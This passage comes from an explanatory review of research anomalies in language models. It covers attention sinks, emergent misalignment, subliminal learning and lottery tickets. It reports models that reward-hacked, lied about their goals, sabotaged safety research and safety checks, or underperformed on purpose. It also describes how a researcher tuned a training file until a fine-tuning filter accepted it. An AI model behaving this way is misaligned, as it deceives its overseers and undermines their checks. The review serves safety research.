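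The spikes lead to sinks through normalisation, which rescales the vector before each block by dividing it by its length and multiplying it by the square root of the number of channels. For example, in an invented vector of 4,096 channels, two channels hold 2,000 and 1,000 and the rest hold 0.2. The vector's length is about 2,236, so after rescaling the two spikes become 57 and 29, and every other channel falls to 0.006. This removes nearly everything that distinguished the token from others, so any token with the same spikes will produce almost the same key in every text. A head can then learn queries that match this key whenever nothing else does.

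Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models from scratch, changing one part of the design at a time to test what depends on what. The sink ratio is the share of heads that give much of their attention to the first token.

| Change | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest spike |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Extra normalisation after each block | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
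| Each channel squashed separately instead of normalised | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| A learned gate on attention outputs | 10.0 | 4.5% | 202 |
| No training on the first 1,000 or so positions | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |

Extra normalisation removed most of the spikes but left the sinks. Excluding the early positions from the training loss produced far fewer sinks but made the spikes ten times as large. So neither anomaly requires the other, and a model can do without either one without any increase in perplexity. But perplexity might not reveal damage to a rarer skill, such as finding one fact in a long document.

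Researchers still disagree about the details of what triggers the spikes. Sun, Canziani and colleagues assumed that one nonlinear function inside the MLP leaves its input almost unchanged for spike tokens. In *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026) found this to be roughly true in only one of the six models they examined. They trace the spikes to a single input channel instead. In Llama 3.2 1B it is channel 894, which had a value of 8.8 for the first token in their example, while every other channel was below 2.

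Mao and colleagues then fed random numbers into the MLP. The output showed massive activations when they moved the largest number into channel 894, but not when they moved it into other channels. This tests the trigger directly and doesn't depend on the meaning of any text. In their analysis too, the output grows with the square of the input, so the disagreement is only about what triggers the amplifier.

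### What sinks are for

Barbero and colleagues think attention sinks help the model by preventing over-mixing. Every attention layer mixes information between tokens, and after enough layers the tokens' vectors could become too similar to be useful. A head that directs its attention to an uninformative first token does little mixing.

They tested the theory in Gemma 7B by changing one word, such as "greatest" to "best", and measuring how far the effect spread to other tokens. It spread much further when they removed the special token at the start of the text. This fits the theory, but the model may never have been trained on text without that token, so part of the extra spread could come from the model no longer working properly.

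One head in Gemma 7B shows more directly how a sink can switch a head off. It responds strongly when the previous token is an apostrophe and otherwise attends to the first token, whose value vector is the shortest. *Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (2024) describes the same pattern in toy transformers with one to three layers and then in Llama and OLMo, where many heads are active on some kinds of text and dormant on others. Sun, Canziani and colleagues' experiment supports this view, since the sinks almost vanished once a model had a built-in gate to turn down a head's output.

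The two groups disagree about whether training on longer texts strengthens sinks. Barbero and colleagues predicted that it would, and report that their training runs confirmed this. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found almost no difference between maximum training lengths of 1,024 and 4,096 tokens. In their runs, sinks depended mainly on whether training included short contexts, and the group suggests that sinks help some heads attend mainly to nearby words. In both accounts, sinks limit how much distant text influences a token, so the disagreement may come from differences in how the groups trained their models.

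*Attention Sinks* (2025) describes a more active role for sinks, which it calls "catch, tag, release". A sink catches the attention of a group of tokens. The head then copies the sink's value vector into all of them, which tags them with a common direction. Later layers can use this tag to find the group again. The paper shows one head with two sinks, where the tokens attending to each sink form separate clusters that are still visible deeper in the network. Some tags also carry information about whether a statement is true.

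This account is mainly about sinks on later tokens such as punctuation, which depend on the text, and the paper presents it as an extension of earlier explanations. It may therefore be compatible with the idea of a switched-off head, even though a sink whose value vector is nearly zero has nothing to tag with. The evidence about truth comes from probes, which can show that information is present but not that the model uses it. If models do use the tags, removing all sinks to save memory might also remove something that matters for reasoning.

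### What engineers gained

Most of the practical benefit so far has gone to people who want models to run faster or on cheaper hardware. In compression, the simplest case, engineers often store activations as 8-bit numbers, which can take only 256 values. If those values must cover everything from −2,600 to 2,600, they are about 20 apart, and a typical activation of 0.2 rounds to zero. Knowing where the massive activations are lets engineers handle them separately.

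Spikes can also cause outright failures. Owen and colleagues describe activations in Gemma 3 that exceeded the largest number a common 16-bit format can hold, about 65,500, and turned into infinities.

Research on sinks has also influenced the design of attention, including the gates that Sun, Canziani and colleagues tested. Newer designs do not always solve the problem. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) reports the same spikes in models that combine ordinary attention with a kind that needs less computation.

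These engineering uses have little to do with safety. A model that handles long conversations with less memory is more useful to everyone, including people who want to misuse it. But the engineering work helped safety research indirectly, because it gave people a reason to find out how sinks work.

### A failure traced to its cause

When asked to repeat a single word many times, some language models eventually stop and produce unrelated text. This is a security problem because the failure has exposed text that models memorised from their training data. The first report of the failure gave only an intuitive explanation for it.

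In *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (2025), Yona, Shumailov and colleagues noticed that repeated words in Llama 2 received about as much attention as the first token of a normal sentence. They therefore looked for the circuit that creates the sink and found two stages. The first attention layer marks the first token. In a later layer, one or two neurons respond to the mark by adding very large values to that token's residual stream, and these values attract attention from then on. Switching off these "sink neurons" shrank the large values on both the first token and repeated words. The team also found such neurons in Llama 1, Llama 3 and Mistral.

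The circuit responds to the hundredth copy of a word as if it were the first token of a text because of how attention works in the first layer. In Llama 2, the heads in this layer attend more to tokens that differ from the current one. The first token has nothing before it, so it can attend only to itself, which gives it a distinctive output. In effect, the layer detects a text that contains only one token. A long run of identical words produces almost the same output, because the average of many identical vectors is that same vector.

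Yona and colleagues proved that this confusion is unavoidable in the limit. Suppose that k other tokens come before n copies of a word. The softmax spreads its weight over more and more tokens as n grows, so the earlier tokens matter less and less. For one layer, the difference between the attention output for the last copy and the output for the word entirely on its own is at most

2 × r × k × e^δ / n

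where r is the length of the longest value vector and δ depends on how far apart the attention scores can be. Doubling n halves this bound. If all the scores are equal and k is 5, for instance, the earlier tokens receive 33% of the attention when n is 10, but only 0.5% when n is 1,000.

Position information does not help, because in these models it affects only the scores, not the values a head copies. The proof extends to any number of layers, as long as a small change in a layer's input cannot cause an unlimited change in its output. With enough repetition, the last copy becomes indistinguishable from a word that stands alone at the start of a text.

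The researchers also used this explanation to design a repair. The model needs a sink on the first token but not on later ones. They recorded the sink neuron's activation on the second token, where it is normally low, and set the neuron to that value on every token after the first. They tested three repaired models on five standard benchmarks, and the changes in score ranged from a loss of 1.83 percentage points to a gain of 0.97.

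Yona and colleagues call these changes negligible. That is fair for Llama 2, which improved on four of the five tests. But Mistral got worse on all five, by 0.68 points on average, so the repair may slightly impair that model.

The study also gave only examples of model output, not a measured success rate, as evidence that the repair works. Some words did not create sinks however often they appeared, and the first layer's behaviour was specific to Llama 2. The study did not explain how a false sink leads to the release of memorised text. The limit result applies to transformers in general, so changing one neuron cannot remove the underlying weakness.

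This is still the clearest case of research on sinks helping safety. The study produced an explanation and an engineering use, and both depended on earlier work. Yona and colleagues began by recognising a sink where there should not have been one, which they could do only because sinks had already been described. A developer could have blocked requests for endless repetition without this research, but that would have left the faulty mechanism in place.

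### A defence against harmful fine-tuning

Many companies let customers fine-tune a model on their own data. Even a small share of harmful examples in that data can undo the model's safety training. *Surgery* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) proposes a defence based on attention sinks.

An attention head's sink divergence, d, is the attention other tokens give to the sink when a harmful request is followed by a harmful answer, minus the attention they give it when the request is followed by a refusal. About half the heads had a positive d, meaning the sink received more attention with the harmful answer. In models fine-tuned with one existing defence, the number of positive heads rose from 553 to 580 as the share of harmful training examples rose from zero to a half.

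Surgery adds a penalty on positive values to the usual loss during fine-tuning:

loss on the customer's data + λ × (average over all heads of the larger of d and 0)

Liu and colleagues fine-tuned three models on 1,000 examples, mostly school mathematics problems, of which 10% were harmful. They then measured how often each model gave unsafe answers to new malicious requests:

| Model | Unsafe, no defence | Unsafe, best rival defence | Unsafe, Surgery | Maths accuracy, no defence | Maths accuracy, Surgery |
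|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 27.6% | 14.8% | 8.9% | 64.7% | 68.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 27.3% | 9.5% | 8.2% | 77.0% | 77.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 27.3% | 17.2% | 11.3% | 90.7% | 89.7% |

Surgery also had the lowest rate of unsafe answers on two other sets of harmful requests, and it added only about three minutes to an eleven-minute fine-tuning run. But the results depend on the settings. Raising λ from 300 to 500 doubled Qwen's rate of unsafe answers to 22.2%. With a learning rate ten times higher, Llama's rate of unsafe answers under Surgery rose to 23.3% and its maths accuracy fell to 6.2%, though most of the rival defences also did badly at that setting.

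The explanation for why the defence works is less certain. Liu and colleagues hypothesise that heads with positive divergence are the ones that learn harmful behaviour. They tested this by disabling heads from each group, but their two descriptions of the result contradict each other. In the main text, they write that disabling more of the positive heads made the model more harmful and that disabling negative heads made it less so. In the figure caption, they write that disabling positive heads suppressed harmfulness. Only the result in the caption supports the hypothesis. The sentence in the main text may be a slip, but this experiment is the main causal evidence for the hypothesis.

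Surgery may also work for a simpler reason, which is that its penalty gives the model extra training in telling harmful answers from refusals. The penalty is computed from harmful requests paired with both. Even when the customer's data contained nothing harmful, Surgery reduced unsafe answers from 15.1% to 5.5%. A penalty on some other property of the heads might have the same effect, and testing one would show whether sinks are essential.

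The experiments also used ordinary harmful examples rather than data designed to defeat this defence. Athalye and colleagues' results with adversarial examples are a good reason to test it against such data.

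## Fine-tuning experiments: emergent misalignment and subliminal learning

Surgery defends against customers' data that contains openly harmful examples. In February 2025, researchers reported that much subtler data can also change a model's behaviour. They fine-tuned a model to write code with security flaws, and in conversations unrelated to code it began to praise Nazis, recommend crimes and declare that AI should enslave humans. They called this emergent misalignment. Unlike attention sinks or grokking, it was clearly a safety problem from the start.

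### A leftover experiment

Jan Betley, a researcher at the non-profit Truthful AI, was studying whether models can describe habits they acquired in fine-tuning, not looking for misalignment. Betley's team submitted a paper on this in autumn 2024 and could have published it soon afterwards, but decided to strengthen it with more experiments. One was a low-priority idea left over from a backlog of failures. The team would train a model to write insecure code and then test whether it could describe that habit.

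The experiment had failed because OpenAI's fine-tuning service rejected the training file for violating its policies. Betley removed examples that looked suspicious, such as code with a variable named "evil_payload", but the service still rejected the file. Betley then had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, rate how suspicious each example would look to a layperson, and searched for the cut-off that kept the most examples while getting the file accepted.

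While trying out the resulting model, Betley asked how aligned it was with human values. Betley had planned to ask about its code and doesn't know why this question came up instead. The model rated itself much lower than the original model rated itself. A colleague, Anna Sztyber-Betley, suggested asking for a napalm recipe, which the model refused to give. But when they asked for three thoughts about humans and AIs, it eventually gave a clearly misaligned answer.

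Several of these steps could easily have failed. Betley might have given up on the file, or OpenAI's filter might have been slightly stricter. The dataset had 6,000 examples, and the team later found that the effect was very weak with 2,000. Even the final wording of the "three thoughts" question produces a misaligned answer only about 5% of the time. If the early wording worked equally well, someone who asked it ten times would have had a 60% chance of seeing nothing wrong. Betley thinks the team was very lucky, and that other people may be coming very close to similar findings and missing them.

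The team also checked whether the result was as surprising as it seemed. Owain Evans, who directs Truthful AI, says in 80,000 Hours' *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning* that they asked people to predict the outcome without revealing it, and that people did not expect it. The survey was small, but it is better evidence that the result was unexpected than researchers' memories of being surprised.

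### What the controls showed

In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on examples that each paired an ordinary coding request with code containing a security flaw, without any comment or warning. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. The researchers then asked it eight open-ended questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. They had another model score the answers for harm and discard incoherent ones. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, and the original never did.

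That rate depends heavily on the questions. Nadaf (2026) points out in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that it was only 6% on 48 questions the team had fixed in advance.

To find the cause, the team changed one part of the training data at a time. Models trained on secure answers to the same requests stayed aligned, so training on code was not enough to cause misalignment. Models also stayed aligned in an "educational" version, where the insecure code was the same but the user had asked for it, for example to teach a class on computer security. Betley and colleagues therefore proposed that the assistant's apparent intent matters, because it is malicious to slip a flaw into a beginner's code but helpful to supply one to a teacher who asks.

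"Emergent Misalignment" also compares the insecure-code models with models trained to comply with harmful requests, which did not become broadly misaligned in the same way. The insecure-code models usually still refused explicit harmful requests, yet gave harmful answers to innocent ones. A safety test that measures only refusals could therefore miss this misalignment.

The effect was nearly absent in weaker models and rose to about 50% in GPT-4.1, a newer OpenAI model. Evans suggests that a weaker model may not understand why an undisclosed flaw is bad for the user. However, other researchers produced emergent misalignment even in models as small as half a billion parameters, using bad medical advice and similar datasets.

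Base models, which have had no training as assistants, also became misaligned, so the effect does not depend on safety training. Stopping the fine-tuning early would not reliably prevent the misalignment, because it did not develop in a separate stage from the ability to write insecure code.

The educational control is the main evidence that intent matters, but its result does not hold in every model. Nadaf repeated the comparison on Qwen2.5-14B, an open model from Alibaba. Versions trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, and those trained on the educational data did so 4.5% to 8.0% of the time. Nadaf did find the expected difference in the first training step, where insecure code pushed the model towards misaligned answers about 7% more strongly than the educational data did. Later training could easily erase a difference that small.

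### A character the model already knew

Evans offers an explanation based on the assistant's personality. A language model's training text describes many kinds of people, and fine-tuning favours whichever personality best fits the new examples. Suppose a model initially gives a generally malicious assistant a probability of 1 in 1,000, and an assistant that is malicious only in Python code a probability of 1 in 100,000. Both would write the insecure code equally often, so the generally malicious assistant remains 100 times as likely however many examples the model is trained on. Evans considers this explanation partial because networks can also learn very specific behaviours.

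Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI looked for such personalities inside GPT-4o (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). They used a sparse autoencoder to split the activations in the middle of the model into 2.1 million features, and measured how active each feature was before and after fine-tuning on bad data. They then steered the model with each of the 1,000 features whose activity had increased the most, by adding a multiple of the feature's direction to the residual stream while the model ran.

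The feature with the strongest effect responds to speech by morally questionable characters, and the researchers named it the "toxic persona". Adding it to the original GPT-4o made the model misaligned, and subtracting it from misaligned models suppressed the bad behaviour. The amount by which this feature had increased also perfectly separated the models trained on bad code or advice from those trained on good versions. Several other influential features were related to sarcasm.

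The team also rewarded reasoning models for wrong answers. Each reward was a single number, which carries far less information than a written example, yet these models became misaligned too. This suggests that the broad pattern of misaligned behaviour was already in the models and easy to bring out. Some of the models wrote in their reasoning about adopting a "bad boy persona".

This is a better result for sparse autoencoders than the failed comparisons with linear probes, and Wang and colleagues say it raised their opinion of the method. But the test was fairly easy, because they already knew what misbehaviour to look for and had questions that brought it out. Soligo and colleagues found a direction that controls misalignment without using an autoencoder to find it. They averaged the difference in activations between aligned and misaligned answers.

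Later work supports the general explanation in other models. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found similar features in four open models. Steering with one of them made Gemma 3 27B give misaligned answers 62% of the time, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning on bad data. Steering with randomly chosen features from the same list of candidates had almost no effect. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reports that some helpful features become weaker during harmful fine-tuning, and that strengthening several of them again can re-align the model.

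Nadaf's experiment tests more directly whether the character exists before fine-tuning. Nadaf gave a Qwen model with no fine-tuning the same answer twice, once after a prompt that described the speaker as reckless and once after a prompt that described the speaker as careful. Because the answer was identical, any difference in the residual stream reflected how the model represented the speaker. Nadaf did this in four unrelated domains and summarised the differences in each as a subspace of 4 dimensions out of 5,120. The four subspaces overlapped by 0.51 on average, where 1 means identical and random subspaces would overlap by about 0.0008 (4/5,120).

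Nadaf then fine-tuned the model on bad advice while removing the shared subspace from its activations at every step:

h′ = h − UUᵀh

where h is a residual stream vector and the columns of U are perpendicular directions of length 1 that span the subspace. UUᵀh is the part of h that lies in the subspace, so subtracting it leaves the model unable to use those directions.

| Intervention on Qwen2.5-14B | Misaligned answers |
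|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on bad advice | 27.7% |
| The same, with a random subspace removed | 27.5% |
| The same, with the persona subspace removed | 0.0% |
| No fine-tuning, persona subspace added | up to 45.4% |

Because Nadaf fixed the subspace before training any misaligned model, the result is good evidence that fine-tuning uses something already present in the model. Removing the subspace is less promising as a remedy. With it removed, the model did not learn to give the bad advice either, so the intervention may prevent it from portraying any bad character. Removing the subspace after fine-tuning eliminated only about a third of the misalignment. All the measurements come from one model.

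### Harmless facts with strange results

If fine-tuning selects a character, harmless training examples can do so too. Evans's team found such a case by accident when they trained a model to answer with bird names that were common in the 19th century but are no longer used. The model began to behave as if it were living in that century. It named the electric telegraph as a recent invention and expressed old-fashioned views about women. The effect appears in only some language models, and the team does not yet know why.

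The researchers then tried to produce misalignment in the same way. They collected 90 innocuous facts that match Adolf Hitler's biography, such as a liking for Wagner's music, and trained a model to describe itself using them. The facts identify Hitler only in combination. The model said its name was Hitler and expressed his political views, which the researchers had deliberately left out of the training data. When the facts made up only 3% of a dataset and had a distinctive format, the model behaved normally unless a question used that format.

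The team calls this weird generalisation. It limits how much developers can achieve by filtering data, because each of the 90 facts would pass a filter that checks examples one at a time. Evans admits that the Hitler experiment was contrived and that it is unclear whether anything similar would happen by accident. The bird-name experiment is more worrying in that respect, since someone could easily want a model to use old words.

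### From the anomaly to a developer's training

The insecure-code dataset was contrived too, so in 2025 researchers at Anthropic tested whether the effect would occur in training close to the company's own. Evans told 80,000 Hours that they gave a Claude model coding tasks and rewarded it for high scores, but made it possible to cheat on some of them. Exploiting a faulty reward like this is called reward hacking. As the model learned to cheat, it also developed bad behaviours unrelated to coding. When a user asked about its goals, it reasoned that its real goal was to get as much reward as possible, then answered that it wanted to be a helpful assistant. When the researchers used it on a real codebase for safety research, it tried to sabotage the work.

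Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found a narrower effect in a version of the reasoning model o3-mini that had learned to cheat on coding tasks. The model gave no misaligned answers on their main test, but when safety checks got in the way of its task, it sabotaged them 32.8% of the time. A comparison model trained with a stricter grader did so 10.4% of the time.

The same line of research produced a countermeasure called inoculation prompting. Developers add an instruction during training that requests or permits the bad behaviour, then leave it out when people use the model. Because the instruction already accounts for the behaviour, training is less likely to change the assistant's character. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained models on insecure code with the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant". When tested without that prompt, the models very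 rarely showed broad misalignment.

This resembles the educational control, which also kept the bad code and changed the request. Daniel Tan and Niels Warncke worked on both studies. The connection between the anomaly and the method is therefore much stronger than a citation alone.

*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic has used inoculation prompting in its production training, and that the technique substantially reduced emergent misalignment in Anthropic's reward-hacking study. This production use is the clearest change in a developer's practice to follow from the research on emergent misalignment, and it came in the same year as the first paper on emergent misalignment.

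Anthropic might have found the link between cheating and broader misalignment without Betley's insecure-code experiment. In 2024, a team led by Anthropic researchers had already shown that rewarding a model for obvious cheating could lead it to cheat in subtler ways. But Evans says the later Anthropic study set out to make Betley's experiment more realistic, and the experiment's educational control had suggested what kind of remedy might work. Without that experiment, finding the link and the remedy would probably have taken longer.

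Researchers have also found misalignment in models that companies use internally. Developers train "helpful-only" models to answer every request, including dangerous ones, to measure what a model could do without safeguards. *(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-tuning* reports that the helpful-only version of Claude Sonnet 4 was somewhat misaligned. Its answers sometimes expressed a wish for fewer restrictions so that it could assist users better. Jinx, a helpful-only version of an open Qwen model, was much more misaligned, and its answers occasionally expressed a wish for world domination. Evans says that Anthropic had not intended or noticed any misalignment in its models. OpenAI was similarly surprised in 2025, when Wang and colleagues found that a helpful-only GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 7% of the time, including unprompted suggestions of suicide to vulnerable users.

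These findings matter because developers use such models to test for dangerous abilities and may use them to train other models. The study of helpful-only models also tested a remedy. Researchers described a well-behaved assistant that complies with every request, then trained models on questions about that character as well as on harmful requests. The resulting models were less misaligned, although some versions were more likely to do badly on purpose on arithmetic tests when a good score would have interfered with their goals. The work exposed a fault in real systems and suggested a way to reduce it, but this is not yet evidence that any company has changed its training methods.

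Not every effort against reward hacking can be credited to research on emergent misalignment, either. In a 2026 assessment of cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic said it had renewed its efforts to fix or remove training environments that encourage misaligned behaviour. The research supports doing this, but researchers had recognised reward hacking as a safety problem since at least 2016.

### Misalignment that returns with a cue

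Dubiński and colleagues tested whether common countermeasures remove emergent misalignment or only hide it. They asked each model the standard questions, then repeated them with some feature of the training data added, such as an instruction to answer as a Python string.

| Training | Model | Misaligned, standard questions | Misaligned, with a cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% insecure code, 80% harmless chat | GPT-4o | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
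| 20% insecure code, 80% harmless chat | GPT-4.1 | Below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 harmless chats | GPT-4o | Near zero | 0.41% |
| Insecure code that the user had requested | GPT-4.1 | Near zero | 7.1% |

Mixing in harmless data made the models look safe but left much of the misalignment in place. Training on harmless data afterwards worked far better, at least for GPT-4o. The last row shows that the educational version of the data is not always harmless. GPT-4.1 trained on it seemed aligned until the team asked questions that resembled that data. With the same cue, GPT-4o, the main model in the original control, gave misaligned answers only 0.3% of the time.

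A cue can also be so ordinary that few safety tests would include it. The team trained GPT-4o on recipes, of which 20% were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model never gave a misaligned answer when a user was bored on a road trip, but it did so 8.7% of the time when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

Inoculation prompting failed most strikingly with the Hitler facts. After training without inoculation, GPT-4.1 identified itself as Hitler in 31% of answers when the question had the right format. The researchers then repeated the training with the prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Most of the resulting models almost never claimed to be Hitler without a prompt, but with the inoculation prompt the rate was close to 100%. Even an instruction never to adopt unexpected characters brought the persona back in a substantial share of answers.

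Other measurements from the same experiment are less dramatic. On the standard questions, the inoculated models gave misaligned answers 6% of the time without the inoculation prompt and 13% with it, compared with 11% for models that had not been inoculated. A differently worded inoculation prompt suppressed the Hitler persona completely unless the test prompt was very similar to it. The result therefore depends heavily on the wording, and nobody yet knows how to choose a safe wording.

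Anthropic's training probably differs from these experiments in a helpful way, because in reinforcement learning a model learns from its own answers. Dubiński and colleagues imitated this by training GPT-4.1 on deliberately wrong trivia answers it had written itself under an inoculation prompt. When the standard questions came with that exact prompt, 11.6% of its answers were misaligned, compared with 21.6% when another model had written the training answers. Similar prompts had no effect on the model trained on its own answers. This is reassuring for GPT-4.1, but training on self-written answers did not help one of the open models they tested, and none of these experiments used reinforcement learning.

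It is hard to guess which prompts will bring the behaviour back. Tan and colleagues found that even "You write secure code" did so to some extent. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues, 2026) compared a model's activations under many different prompts with its activations during inoculated training. In a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, this similarity had a rank correlation of 0.89 with how much misalignment each prompt produced, compared with 0.67 for similarity in the meaning of the text. A developer could use such a measure to decide which prompts to test first, though the evidence is only correlational and comes from two models in one family.

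### How robust the effect is

Several groups have reproduced emergent misalignment, but its strength varies widely with the data and the model. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) tested for a broader range of bad behaviours after training on insecure code, and lists seven models with between 4 and 120 billion parameters as showing no emergent misalignment. By contrast, *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) found that misalignment spread easily from one subject to another, though less evenly from one kind of task to another, such as from tutoring to giving critiques. Insecure code seems to be a weak trigger for many models, so a negative result with it doesn't show that a model is immune.

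The strongest challenge concerns how easily the effect can be reversed. Wang and colleagues reported that 35 training steps on secure code, of four examples each, reduced misaligned answers from 17.7% to 0.1%. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) saw something similar at first. They trained Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. About 40 safe examples were enough to re-align the model, and it stayed aligned through the second round of risky training.

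Rao and colleagues then noticed that the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When they made the lengths similar, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and the re-aligned model could become misaligned again. They also could not consistently match the model's behaviour to a sudden turn in its parameters that an earlier study had linked to misalignment.

The title of their paper overstates these results. Rao and colleagues did reproduce emergent misalignment, but the quick and lasting cure mostly disappeared. They fine-tuned only one model and relied mainly on one dataset. Still, a difference in length is easy to overlook, and other claims of fast re-alignment need the same check.

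How often ordinary data would cause the problem is also uncertain. Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for text that activated the persona features, and found many stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on those documents did not reliably make models misaligned, but it did after a language model rewrote the same content as questions and answers. They write that language models generated all the datasets known to cause emergent misalignment. This makes accidental misalignment from human writing look less likely, but it offers little reassurance to developers who increasingly train on text written by models.

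### A liking for owls in lists of numbers

Some of the same researchers found that text written by a model can pass on a trait even when the text has nothing to do with that trait. Cloud and colleagues (2025) called this subliminal learning. They gave a "teacher" model a preference, such as a love of owls, and had it continue lists of random-looking numbers. They removed everything except properly formatted numbers and fine-tuned a "student" model on the lists. The student preferred owls about 60% of the time.

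The effect was much stronger when the teacher and student came from the same starting model. Numbers from a GPT model did not pass the preference on to a Llama model. Evans takes this as evidence that the numbers don't contain a hidden code, because models from different companies learn from similar text and so should recognise similar associations.

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that helps explain why the starting model matters. In simplified form, suppose that the student has the original parameters and the teacher's parameters differ from them by a small change Δ. On any input, this changes the teacher's output by about JΔ, where the matrix J records how sensitive each output is to each parameter. If the student takes one small training step to imitate that output, its parameters move by a positive multiple of JᵀJΔ. The part of this movement in the teacher's direction is proportional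 to

Δ · (JᵀJΔ) = ‖JΔ‖²

A squared length cannot be negative, so the step never takes the student away from the teacher, whatever the input is about.

For example, suppose a model has two parameters and the teacher has raised both by 0.1. If a number output has a sensitivity of 1 to the first parameter and 0.5 to the second, the teacher's output differs from the student's by 0.15. Training the student to match that output moves its parameters in a ratio of 2 to 1, both in the same direction as the teacher's. If either parameter also affects what the model says about owls, the student's statements about owls change too. In a model with a different starting point, the same parameters may have different effects, so the argument no longer applies.

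The theorem covers one small step and doesn't establish how strong the effect will be. It also doesn't directly cover a teacher whose love of owls comes only from a prompt, since prompting doesn't change the teacher's parameters.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that the effect is fragile in open models. LoRA leaves a model's original weights W₀ alone and learns a small addition to them:

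W = W₀ + (α/r) × BA

B and A are two narrow matrices, α sets the size of the change, and the rank r limits how many independent directions the change can have. Nief and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on numbers from a teacher that loved wolves. Before training, the model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers about animals. After training, the rate depended strongly on the rank:

| Rank | 2 | 8 | 32 | 128 | 512 |
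|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers that mention wolves | 1.0% | 20.8% | 50.4% | 37.1% | 10.3% |

The effect disappeared when the researchers trained all of the model's parameters instead of using LoRA. It also largely depended on using the same system prompt in training and testing. With rank-32 LoRA, replacing Qwen's usual prompt with one that called the model ChatGPT reduced the rate from 50.4% to 19.9%. As in conditional misalignment, a trait learned subliminally may therefore show only when something in the conversation matches the training data.

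Calling the effect an artefact of LoRA may be too strong. Cloud and colleagues found it most reliably in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's service, and OpenAI does not disclose its method. LoRA is also a common way to fine-tune models, so a problem limited to LoRA could still affect many of them.

The practical lesson so far is that filtering may not be enough to make distillation safe. Distillation is the common practice of training one model (the student) on the output of another (the teacher). If the teacher has a hidden flaw and is closely related to the student, the student may pick up the flaw even when bad content has been filtered out of that output. Using a teacher from a different model family should greatly reduce the risk, and so should testing the student under the system prompt it saw in training.

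## Anomalies that led to little or turned out to be artefacts

People remember most of the anomalies described so far because they led to something useful. Others attracted as much work but contributed little to safety research. A few turned out to be artefacts of how researchers measured something or set up an experiment.

Anomalies can attract much research even when the payoff is small. Jeffares and van der Schaar counted 389 papers accepted at three major machine-learning conferences in 2024 that mentioned lottery tickets, double descent or grokking. Grokking is also rare in practice, but studying it at least produced an unusually complete explanation.

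### Lottery tickets

Engineers have known since the 1980s that they can delete many of a trained network's weights without losing accuracy. This is called pruning, and it can remove more than 90% of the weights. But when people trained the pruned design from scratch, it learned more slowly and ended up less accurate. Frankle and Carbin (2018), in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, reported an exception. Their procedure had four steps:

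1. Give a network random starting weights and save a copy of them.
2. Train the network.
3. Delete the weights that have ended up closest to zero.
4. Reset the remaining weights to their saved starting values and train again.

Repeating the cycle worked better than deleting everything at once. Removing 20% of the remaining weights each round leaves about 21% after seven rounds (0.8⁷). A network for recognising handwritten digits, cut to that size, reached its lowest loss on held-out examples 38% sooner than the full network. With 3.6% of its weights, it still learned about as well as the full network.

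The starting values mattered. When Frankle and Carbin kept the same connections but drew new random weights, the network with 21% of its weights remaining took 2.5 times as long to reach its lowest loss and was half a percentage point less accurate. They called the successful subnetworks winning tickets and proposed that every large, randomly initialised network contains one.

If people could find the tickets in advance, they could train small networks from the start and save a great deal of computation. But the procedure identifies a ticket only by training the large network first. Finding the 21% ticket takes seven training runs, not counting the run that uses it. *No Free Prune* (2024) points out that this defeats the original purpose. It also argues on theoretical grounds that there may be no shortcut, because the choice of weights to keep contains information about the training data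 that nobody has before training.

Several groups tried to find a shortcut anyway. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020), in *Pruning Neural Networks at Initialization*, compared the leading methods on image networks. These were the largest shares of the weights that each approach could remove without reducing accuracy:

| Network | Random pruning before training | Best method before training | Pruning after training |
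|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 20% | 59% | 93.1% |
| ResNet-18 | 20% | 89.3% | 96.5% |

On two other networks, the methods for pruning before training kept full accuracy only when they deleted so few weights that random deletion did just as well. Frankle and colleagues then randomly shuffled which weights were deleted within each layer, and accuracy stayed the same or improved. The methods were therefore useful for choosing how many weights to delete from each layer, but not which ones. Shuffling does reduce accuracy when the pruning happens after training.

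By 2023 Frankle had lost interest in the topic. Jeffares and van der Schaar quote him saying "I really don't think people should be working on lottery tickets", although he thought the original paper still held lessons about how to do science. *A Survey of Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) still listed efficiency and scalability as open issues. Jeffares and van der Schaar credit the research with influencing later ways to compress models and to fine-tune only a small part of them. These are indirect engineering uses, and even if the research had led to more efficient training, that would not have made models safer.

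### Double descent

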